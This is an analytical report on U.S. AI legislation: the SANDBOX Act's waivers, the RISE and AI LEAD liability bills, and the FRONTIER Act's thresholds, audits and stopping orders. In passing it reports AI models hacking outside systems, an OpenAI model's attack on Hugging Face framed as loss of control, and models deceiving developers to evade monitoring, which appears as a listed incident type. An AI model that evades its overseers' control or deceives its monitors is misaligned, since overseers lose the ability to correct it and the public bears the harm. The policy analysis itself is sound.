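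If an agency denies a company's waiver application, the company can appeal to the OSTP director, who can overrule the agency after deciding that the appeal "sufficiently addresses" the agency's concerns. The director can also apply for a waiver of any rule without a company's request. Kraus points out that if the agency refuses, the director rules on their own appeal. Once the director obtains such a waiver, any company can apply to use it.

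### A lender that can't explain its refusals

Larkmoor, a hypothetical online lender, scores customers with an AI model that weighs thousands of details about each one. Its engineers can't reliably tell which details led to a refusal, but Regulation B, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, gives customers who are refused credit a right to the specific main reasons, and a low score is not a sufficient reason. According to Kraus, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing the duty to explain refusals, since it limits the use of models that are hard to understand.

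Larkmoor applies for a waiver, promising faster loans. The obvious risk is that a customer with an error in their file never learns of it and keeps getting refused. This would not physically harm anyone's health or property, so Larkmoor would mainly have to address it as a possible unfair practice. Because the bill lets agencies list other foreseeable risks, the Bureau could also raise discrimination, which the duty to give reasons helps to expose. But the bill's test for weighing benefits against risks mentions only the three named kinds of risk.

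Suppose everyone uses all the time allowed, without an extension. OSTP forwards the completed application on day 14, and the Bureau denies it on day 104. Larkmoor appeals on day 110, the OSTP director overrules the Bureau on day 170, and Larkmoor gets its agreement on day 215, about seven months after applying.

The waiver might not help Larkmoor much, because Congress wrote the duty to give specific reasons into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself, and OSTP can't waive a statute. Larkmoor would escape the Bureau's more detailed requirements, but a court might still decide that telling an applicant "your score was too low" breaks the law. A bank could gain more from a waiver of the 2011 federal guidance on managing the risks of quantitative models, because no statute sets out that guidance in similar detail. Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, doesn't want regulators to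 apply the guidance to generative AI.

The Bureau could not fine Larkmoor for breaking the waived rule while the waiver lasted and Larkmoor kept to its agreement. Customers could still sue for actual damages. Larkmoor would have to state on a public website that its product might not work as intended, keep records, and report on risks and benefits near the start, middle and end of the period. It would also have to notify OSTP and the Bureau of any harmful incident within 72 hours after it happened. A company might not know about the harm by then, so the 72 hours should start when the company discovers it. If Larkmoor broke the agreement, it would get at least 30 days to fix the problem before OSTP could revoke the waiver.

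### From temporary waiver to permanent repeal

A waiver lasts two years, and the company can renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. (Nabil gives a maximum of twelve, but that is how long the whole program lasts.) OSTP "shall grant" a renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and can't fix the violation. A new president who disliked a predecessor's waivers might therefore have trouble ending them.

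Each year, soon after May 1, the OSTP director would send Congress a "special message" listing the rules that agencies had waived or refused to waive, and recommending rules to amend or repeal. The director could recommend repealing a rule "for any reason", so the recommendation need not be based on anything learned from the sandbox. One clause requires the director to explain why every rule on the lists of waivers and refusals should be amended or repealed. Read literally, the clause covers even rules that had just proved useful, which is probably a drafting mistake.

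Members of Congress could then introduce a joint resolution to repeal or rewrite some or all of the listed rules. Committees would have ten legislative days to act before losing control of the resolution, and Congress would have 60 legislative days to finish. Unlike the Congressional Review Act, this procedure would apply to old rules and allow precise amendments.

The bill's text doesn't quite allow repeal by simple majorities without a filibuster, though Kraus reads it that way and Cruz probably intended it. The bill limits House debate to two hours. In the Senate, it prevents a filibuster of the motion to take up the resolution but doesn't limit debate on the resolution itself, so opponents could apparently still force supporters to find 60 votes.

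### What frontier developers would gain

Frontier developers would have gained little directly from waivers in 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order, Commerce had not finished its rule, and no federal regulation specified how developers should test a general-purpose model before releasing it.

AI developers would have benefited mostly through their customers. Steptoe, a law firm, compares the bill to a government-wide program of enforcement discretion and sees it as a powerful tool for companies deploying AI in highly regulated industries. If hospitals and banks can use AI more freely, they will buy more of it. Meta gives a similar reason for supporting the proposal in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, where it praises the proposal's "broad scope" because a wide range of business practices and research could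 benefit.

The AFL-CIO is more concerned about future rules. It argues that because there is no comprehensive federal AI regulation yet, the bill would exempt companies from whatever came later, for up to a decade. This is the most important objection for anyone who wants compute thresholds, but its strength depends on where Congress puts the duties.

Hawley and Blumenthal put their threshold and duties in the statute itself, so OSTP could not waive them. But if the Energy Department wrote a rule defining what it means to "participate" in its testing program, a developer could ask for a waiver of that rule. More of the 2024 bill from Romney's group would have been open to waiver, because it left agencies to write the standards for red-teaming and for protecting model weights. Cruz's bill has no exception for national security rules, and national security is not one of the three risks it names.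 Congress could protect such standards by exempting them from the sandbox.

### The hearing of September 10

Cruz presented the bill at a Commerce subcommittee hearing on the day he introduced it. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, who would run the program. Cruz also released a wider framework that morning. One of its five parts was about removing obstacles to innovation, and the others covered free speech, conflicting state laws, scams and "human value and dignity", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's transcript.

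Cruz defended the bill partly by citing the race with China. More specifically, he argued that entrepreneurs need room to build things that older rules obstruct, within limits that protect health and consumers. "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," he said, because people using AI would "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". This is true of statutes and state law, but not of the regulations a company has persuaded the government to waive, which also have the force of law.

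Kratsios gave the best evidence that sandboxes can lead to better regulation. He said that data from a drone pilot program created in Trump's first term had made possible a new aviation rule on flying drones beyond the operator's sight. The example only partly applies to S. 2750, because the drone rule came from the aviation regulator, while Cruz's bill would let the White House overrule the regulator.

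Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, raised this problem. She asked Kratsios whether he had in mind solutions for particular uses or an "AI Czar" waving a wand and saying yes or no every day. "No, no, that sits with the agencies," he replied. Under the bill, however, the agencies would have made only the first decision, and Kratsios would have had the final say.

Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat whose state had launched its own AI sandbox that summer, doubted that OSTP was the right office to run a federal one, "if we need one at all". Blackburn welcomed the bill and mentioned her own proposal for a quantum technology sandbox. Kratsios told another senator that AI rules should be specific to each sector, since a medical diagnostic and a self-driving car need different ones. This need for different rules is also a reason to leave the final decision to the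 agencies that know those sectors.

### Objections from the left and the free-market right

The Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 groups, called the bill "a moratorium by another name". Public Citizen, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Union of Concerned Scientists were among the groups that signed its letter. The signers objected that agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts but not the people a waiver might hurt, and that a notice on a website is poor protection for children and the elderly.

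Both complaints are fair. But the coalition overstates its case when it argues that the bill could apply to any law that covers an AI company and would free companies from responsibility for harm. Statutes would still apply, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages.

James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform warns in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that a White House office could hand out exemptions as political favors. The bill requires annual reports to Congress that name the companies with waivers and include the related application materials. These reports would make favoritism easier to see but wouldn't prevent it, since the bill has no rule for choosing between applicants with equally good cases.

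Nabil, who works for the free-market National Taxpayers Union Foundation, shares the worry about well-connected firms. He likes sandboxes, but he thinks they should teach regulators which rules to change for everyone, whereas Cruz defines the program's purpose as jobs, economic opportunity and AI development. OSTP isn't a regulator and lacks the expertise of one. Ten years is also far longer than a test needs, since most financial sandboxes last six months to two years. Nabil proposes that agencies run separate sandboxes for each sector, with published selection criteria and periods of one or two years.

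Nabil also shows that a sandbox can fail to attract any companies. At least ten states opened one for financial technology, and by late 2021 several had admitted no companies, while Hong Kong's had accepted more than 200. Utah's sandbox for legal services admitted 31 firms within a year, which he credits to clear eligibility rules and steady contact with the regulator.

The bill's defenders can answer the charge of favoritism by pointing out that any company could apply to use a waiver that OSTP had obtained on its own initiative. They also welcome the pressure on agencies. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology group, praises the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators", and Americans for Tax Reform likes the prospect of a list of "every dumb rule standing in the way".

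Some rules fit AI badly, and delays harm people who would benefit from a better medical test or a safer car. But Kraus argues that self-driving cars need new standards rather than none. The bill would let Congress amend or repeal old rules, and he thinks it may be a mistake not to encourage amendment over repeal. Limiting waivers to two or three years and removing OSTP's power to overrule agencies on safety would preserve most of what makes a sandbox useful.

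### A bill with one sponsor

Despite its corporate support, the bill has no cosponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics' FYI bill tracker. It went to the Commerce Committee, and the tracker lists no action since its introduction. That is surprising, because Cruz chairs the committee and could have scheduled a markup himself.

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attacks the bill as an unprecedented mechanism for deregulation. By then the CLARITY Act, a bill on digital assets, also included a federal AI sandbox. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that civil rights, labor and consumer groups urged the Senate in August to remove the sandbox. Cruz's bill will expire with the current Congress unless it becomes law first.

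## The RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act: two opposite answers on liability

Cruz's sandbox would have let people keep suing AI companies for actual damages. Two other 2025 Senate bills addressed such lawsuits. In June, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (S. 2081), which would protect AI developers from some lawsuits. In September, Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would make developers easier to sue. Neither bill has a compute threshold, so both would apply to models of any size.

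### Whom the RISE Act protects

The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional is an individual, such as a doctor or lawyer, who is licensed, is bound by professional standards and owes clients a duty of care. If a patient asks a chatbot for medical advice without going through a doctor, the Act would not protect the developer.

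"Developer" includes the company that trained the model, anyone who modifies it and anyone who sells it under their own brand. An AI company and a start-up that turns its model into an app for hospitals could therefore both claim immunity if each meets the conditions.

Some of the RISE Act's definitions could cause trouble. An error is partly defined as a false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Read literally, this protects developers better against foreseeable mistakes than unforeseeable ones, when it should do the reverse. A second part of the definition, about products that don't work as claimed, would probably cover most unforeseeable mistakes. A learned professional must also exercise independent judgment when using AI. A patient's lawyer could argue that a doctor who just copied the model's answer exercised none, and that the developer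 therefore has no immunity.

In the press release *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis said her bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and that professionals are ultimately responsible for their advice. Her office argued that current law exposes developers to lawsuits even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differences between states discourage investment. The bill doesn't give professionals any new duty. They would be responsible because malpractice law would still apply to them, while the developer would usually not be liable.

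### What a developer must publish

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before deploying the product and keep them up to date. One is a model card, a technical description of the product's training data sources, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as the model cards of the developer's industry peers, which is a weak standard if the whole industry publishes little.

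A model specification contains the instructions that set the product's intended behavior. These include the system prompt (text the model receives before the user's question), any written principles used in training, and guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing when making it. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

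The developer has 30 days to update these materials after it deploys a new version or discovers a new and material failure mode. If it misses this deadline, it loses its immunity under this clause only if the missed update also causes harm after the deadline. VentureBeat (2025) omitted the harm requirement when it reported that the shield disappears if the developer misses the deadline.

Immunity never covers recklessness or willful misconduct. People could also still bring state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

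The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, advised Lummis's office on the bill and "tentatively" endorsed it. According to VentureBeat, Daniel Kokotajlo of the project had three reservations: a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret, 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and companies might redact too much. The first is the most serious, because a developer with few professional customers would gain little from the immunity and so would have little reason to publish anything. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires disclosure, but only to the government, whereas disclosures under the RISE Act would be public.

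The bill went to the Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics lists no cosponsors and no action since its introduction.

### A missed drug interaction

Researchers asked ChatGPT whether patients could take Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, with the heart drug verapamil. ChatGPT reported no interaction, but the combination can cause dangerously low blood pressure (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*). Suppose a doctor gets the same wrong answer from an AI assistant and prescribes Paxlovid to a patient on verapamil, who collapses and suffers lasting injury.

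Under current law, the patient can sue the doctor for malpractice and has a strong case, because a competent prescriber would have recognized the danger. The hospital is usually liable too if it employs the doctor.

Suing the developer is harder. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, including AI. Courts were reluctant to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object, and plaintiffs struggled when they couldn't identify a specific design defect. In *Sampson v. HeartWise*, a 2023 case, doctors followed a heart-screening program that wrongly classified a young adult as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The court allowed the claim against the doctors to go to trial but dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly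 because the developer's license gave doctors the final decision.

The law on whether software counts as a product may be changing. In May 2025, a federal court treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. The case also involved a chatbot that its user dealt with directly, without a doctor as intermediary. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes courts as still reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, especially when it only gives advice.

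Under the RISE Act, the patient could still sue the doctor and the hospital, but not a developer that had met the conditions. Suppose the developer discovers on March 1 that its assistant misses this interaction, which gives it until March 31 to update its documents. If the patient collapses on March 20 without an update, the developer is immune unless its silence was reckless. It loses that immunity if the patient collapses on April 10 and an update would have warned the doctor. A court might well consider it reckless to stay silent for weeks about a potentially fatal error, but Lummis could have set a shorter deadline for dangerous failures.

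The patient would be worst off if the mistake were harder to spot and the doctor had reasonably relied on the assistant. The doctor would not be negligent and the developer would be immune, so the patient might get no compensation.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate contracts that make developers pay for errors in a model's output. The RISE Act could undermine those contracts, because its immunity applies to "any claim arising under State law" over an error, and contract claims usually arise under state law. A court might not let a developer use the immunity to escape its own promise, but the bill should have an exception for contracts.

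There is still a good case for the RISE Act. A doctor can examine the patient and read the whole medical history, which a developer can't do. If developers could be sued over every bad outcome, some would keep useful tools off the market. But this argument depends on the doctor being able to catch the model's mistakes. Mello and Guha found that AI performs differently for different groups of patients, which makes it hard for a doctor to know when an output is unreliable. The developer can often find this out more easily.

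### AI as a product

Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act at a hearing where three parents testified about chatbots that had harmed their children. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley said parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. The sponsors would apply the same principle to AI.

Under the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a developer would be liable if any of these caused harm:

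- It failed to take reasonable care in designing the product.
- It failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
- It made a specific promise about the product that turned out to be untrue.
- It sold or distributed the product in a defective condition that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse.

The last of these is strict liability, which means the developer pays even if it "exercised all possible care". Harm includes physical injury, property damage, financial or reputational injury, and emotional distress.

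The bill's definition of an AI system covers software that helps make predictions or decisions using almost any "algorithmic or computational methods", so a simple formula for scoring loan applications might count. Its definition of a developer is as broad as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's, but no compute threshold narrows it.

Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. The main section's heading refers to "harm to business or consumer", but the bill doesn't list companies among those who can sue, which may be an oversight. Plaintiffs would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill would override state law only where the two conflicted, and states could set stronger protections.

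### The same patient under the AI LEAD Act

The patient could sue the developer for careless design. Normally the patient would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, perhaps one that checked every answer against a database of drug interactions. But a court could infer a defect without proof of the specific flaw if such accidents ordinarily result from defects. The patient then wouldn't have to explain exactly why the model went wrong, which would help with the problem Mello and Guha found.

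To win a claim about warnings, the patient would have to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The developer could argue that the risk was obvious to its ordinary user, a doctor, or that the doctor's carelessness was the real cause of the injury. It would have more trouble relying on its license, because the bill voids contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

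The strict liability claim might be the easiest for the patient. The AI LEAD Act applies the alternative-design requirement to the careless-design claim but doesn't clearly repeat it for strict liability. It also doesn't define "defective condition", so judges would have to decide whether one wrong answer in 10,000 makes a medical assistant defective.

The doctor counts as a "deployer", meaning someone who uses or operates the product. Deployers are normally liable under the bill only if they substantially modify the product or intentionally misuse it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer can "be held liable to the same extent" as the developer. A doctor who chose and used the assistant carefully could then owe damages for a bankrupt start-up's defective product, with only a right to seek repayment from the start-up. Congress should limit this rule to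 deployers who were careless.

| Whom the patient could sue | Current law | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes, for malpractice | Unchanged | Malpractice claim remains; may also have to stand in for an insolvent developer |
| Hospital employing the doctor | Usually, for the doctor's malpractice | Unchanged | Same as the doctor |
| Developer | Possible but difficult | No, if it met the conditions and was not reckless | Yes, on any of four grounds |

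The two bills give opposite answers on liability only when a professional uses the AI. The RISE Act would not protect a chatbot company from lawsuits by the parents who testified at Durbin's hearing.

Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in the AI LEAD Act. Plaintiffs may struggle to show that a system that keeps learning was already defective when the developer sold it. The bill also covers lawsuits over harm from before its enactment, which the firm thinks could be unfair. Although retroactive liability can compensate past victims, it can't make developers more careful about products they have already released.

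The bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and BillTrack50 (2025), a legislation tracker, lists no later action. Blackburn put a version of it in her draft.

### Paying for harm or preventing it

A compute threshold would not help the patient on verapamil. A medical model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^22 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. Even if a model exceeded the threshold, the Energy Department would look for dangers such as weapons risks and loss of control, not bad prescriptions. Liability covers small models and mistakes that no official thought to test for, and it can compensate the victim. It also leaves precautions to the developer, who usually knows the product best.

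In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, a Harvard scholar of law and economics, identifies four factors for choosing between liability and regulation: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

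The ability to pay matters most for catastrophes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies parties that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend $500 million to remove the risk, even though society would be better off if it did.

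A developer might also avoid a lawsuit because investigators might never find out which model terrorists had used to help make a biological weapon. Officials with classified knowledge could know more than the developer about how dangerous the model's answers were. Testing every AI product before release would be hugely expensive, but a threshold of 10^26 operations limits the work to a few developers. Together, these points make a strong case for duties before release when the possible harm is enormous or irreversible.

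Bringing in insurers is one response to the problem of payment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favors strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, and explores whether insurance could help regulate frontier developers. A cap on liability would make the risk easier to insure, but the developer still wouldn't pay for damage above the cap.

Congress can use both liability and safety regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators have imperfect information and some of those who cause harm never pay for it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly argues that tort law, the law of civil injuries, can't prevent every harm from frontier AI and needs regulation alongside it. Hawley evidently agreed, since he introduced the AI LEAD Act on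 the same day as his testing bill.

*Reason* objected that both of Hawley's bills would divert companies' time and money to safety from keeping America's lead in AI. The objection is stronger against the AI LEAD Act, because a lawsuit under it could ruin a start-up that could never afford to train a model above the threshold. One compromise would give careful developers some legal protection without full immunity. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors a complete safe harbor from tort claims over users' misuse, but it also suggests a rebuttable presumption, which a plaintiff could overcome with enough evidence. In the RISE Act, such a presumption would reward developers for publishing and still give an injured patient a chance in court.

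After OpenAI and other companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems, senators discussed both approaches at a hearing on September 30, 2026. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Blumenthal urged support for the Energy Department testing bill, while Hawley promoted a new bill that would make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness is much harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, and even the RISE Act's immunity doesn't cover it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, recommended strict liability for developers and warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for humans.

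Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

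Other senators were considering a way to combine the two approaches. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that they debated letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would let officials examine those steps before anyone was hurt, whereas courts usually do so only afterward.

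## The FRONTIER Act of 2026: the same threshold with audits and a revenue test

Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had already drafted a bill that would have outsiders check a developer's precautions before anyone was hurt. Their FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) uses the same threshold as S. 2938 but relies on published safety plans and private auditors instead of government testing. It also sorts developers by revenue and spending, and places the most requirements on the largest ones.

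### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in early June 2026. The draft was 269 pages long and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Representatives Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam also supported it, giving it three backers from each party. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

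One likely reason was that the draft would have preempted state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, though only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a different objection, from a safety group that said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

*A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, links the draft's audits to a bill the Illinois legislature had just passed. It calls the auditors "state-licensed", but according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Department's AI testing center would license them.

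On July 23, the same six members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would now do the licensing. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for the testing center, but the July bill authorizes no money for the new office. The office would have 180 days to write most of its rules and could charge large developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them.

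### The threshold and the revenue test

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so the weather-forecasting model that S. 2938 would cover is exempt.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A company therefore couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into separate runs, which might work under S. 2938.

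The June draft defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. That figure is not in the July bill, which looks at the previous 36 months and adds a test of spending on AI development:

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Report at each release; incident reports |
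| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed organization |

The spending test is an improvement, because a company funded by investors can train a very capable model before it has many customers. But a developer has to meet both the spending test and the revenue test. One that spent $20 billion but released and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier and would not have to file a release report. Its main duty would be to report incidents. A developer building superintelligence in secret might fit this description, so Congress should let very high spending alone qualify a company.

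The definition of an affiliate also almost certainly contains a drafting mistake. It covers only companies linked by control "through an intermediary", whereas laws of this kind usually cover direct control as well. Under a literal reading, a large technology company that directly owned an AI lab would not be the lab's affiliate, and its revenue would not count toward the revenue test.

The sponsors removed some protection for small firms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) excluded anyone with $50 million or less in annual revenue from its definition of a frontier developer, but the July bill has no such floor. A ten-person start-up that fine-tuned a published frontier model could count as a frontier developer, because the compute total includes the original training run. Its duties would be much lighter than under S. 2938, but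 it could be fined up to $1 million a day for ignoring them.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

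- gives help that is not publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Cyber weapons were not on the June list. The sponsors also added an exclusion for information that people can already find in much the same form, as long as the source is not another foundation model. This partly solves a problem with the 2024 Romney bill, whose baseline for dangerous help would have risen as weaker models improved. A developer can't use the new exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot, but it could still argue that the chatbot's help is "publicly available", because the first item uses that phrase without a similar limit.

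The definition is much narrower than the list of adverse incidents in S. 2938, which includes lost civil liberties and damage to labor markets, so the auditors' job is more manageable.

The standard they would apply is more doubtful. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but would have a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse that bet. The sponsors could have also set a maximum acceptable risk.

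### Frameworks, release reports and incidents

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would explain how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally, and how it protects the weights. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework, which the developer would review every year. The developer would also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from its own use of its models. S. 2938 does not require routine reporting on internal use.

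The bill would require frontier developers of any size to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. The report would describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, any assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's framework, and their results. A small developer wouldn't need a framework, so its report might contain almost nothing about risk.

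Developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. The June draft had allowed 15 days. Incidents include theft of the weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

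The OpenAI attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a loss of control, but the bill doesn't define the phrase. After that attack, Subramanyam, one of the six sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models, and he pushed for a markup in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public, including employees, could confidentially report a critical safety incident, but a company can break the law without causing one, for instance by ignoring its own framework. The June draft would also have entitled an employee who suffered retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that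 under the July bill, an employee could use the reporting channel and then lose their job. The sponsors should restore the June protections.

### Private auditors instead of the Energy Department

The FRONTIER Act would have developers assess their own models and outsiders check their work, whereas S. 2938 would have the Department of Energy test the models.

A large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to determine whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no license. Because the audit would assess compliance, a developer could pass by following a weak framework, as long as the framework met the Under Secretary's minimum.

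Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks and precautions are good enough. The organization would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the organization would have another seven days to give its opinion of those plans. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to carry out the fixes, though the Under Secretary's regulations might. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report, which is more than the public would get under S. 2938.

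The Foundation for American Innovation attacked Blackburn's draft but likes this approach. In a commentary for the foundation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the sponsors for choosing to license organizations to judge each developer's framework rather than write detailed technical standards into law. This is an advantage because the tests of 2026 could be useless by 2028.

But the developer chooses and pays its assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies rated many of those bonds far too generously. The sponsors have tried to prevent this. The yearly auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. A verification organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its license if models it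 verified turn out to have inadequate precautions.

The bill would also weaken one incentive for careful work by giving licensed organizations immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Some protection may be necessary to get firms to do this work at all, but the immunity would cover even gross negligence. A government tester has no client to please, so the best arrangement might be to let the Under Secretary assign the assessors and charge developers for their work.

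### Stopping a model

Under S. 2938, release depends on the developer's cooperation, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer wouldn't need to wait for approval or an audit, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could apply to the model's development and internal use as well as its release.

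Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer from earlier, releases its model and the Secretary serves a provisional order on July 1. The Secretary must normally give Fernhill notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. Fernhill has until July 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by August 10, and the provisional order lapses on August 15 unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued on August 15 lasts until November 13, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on new findings. Until there is a final order, Fernhill can challenge the provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. Its model could be off the market for more than six weeks before a judge considers the evidence.

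Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a risk of harm. If a model available today might help someone build a weapon in three years, the risk is arguably present today. A court might require something closer to an emergency, given the section's title, but the sponsors should specify that the harm itself must be near.

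The order would come too late for a developer like Saltmarsh that had already published its weights. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a stranger who had downloaded a copy. The release report wouldn't help much, because a developer can publish it on the day of release. Verification organizations monitor internal use at the largest developers and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, so they might give earlier warning.

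### What developers hand over

S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy demand a model's weights, code and training data. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would receive incident reports, risk summaries, assessment reports and unredacted copies of what developers publish. Officials could also ask for the material supporting a licensed organization's assessment, but the bill does not require developers to send them model weights.

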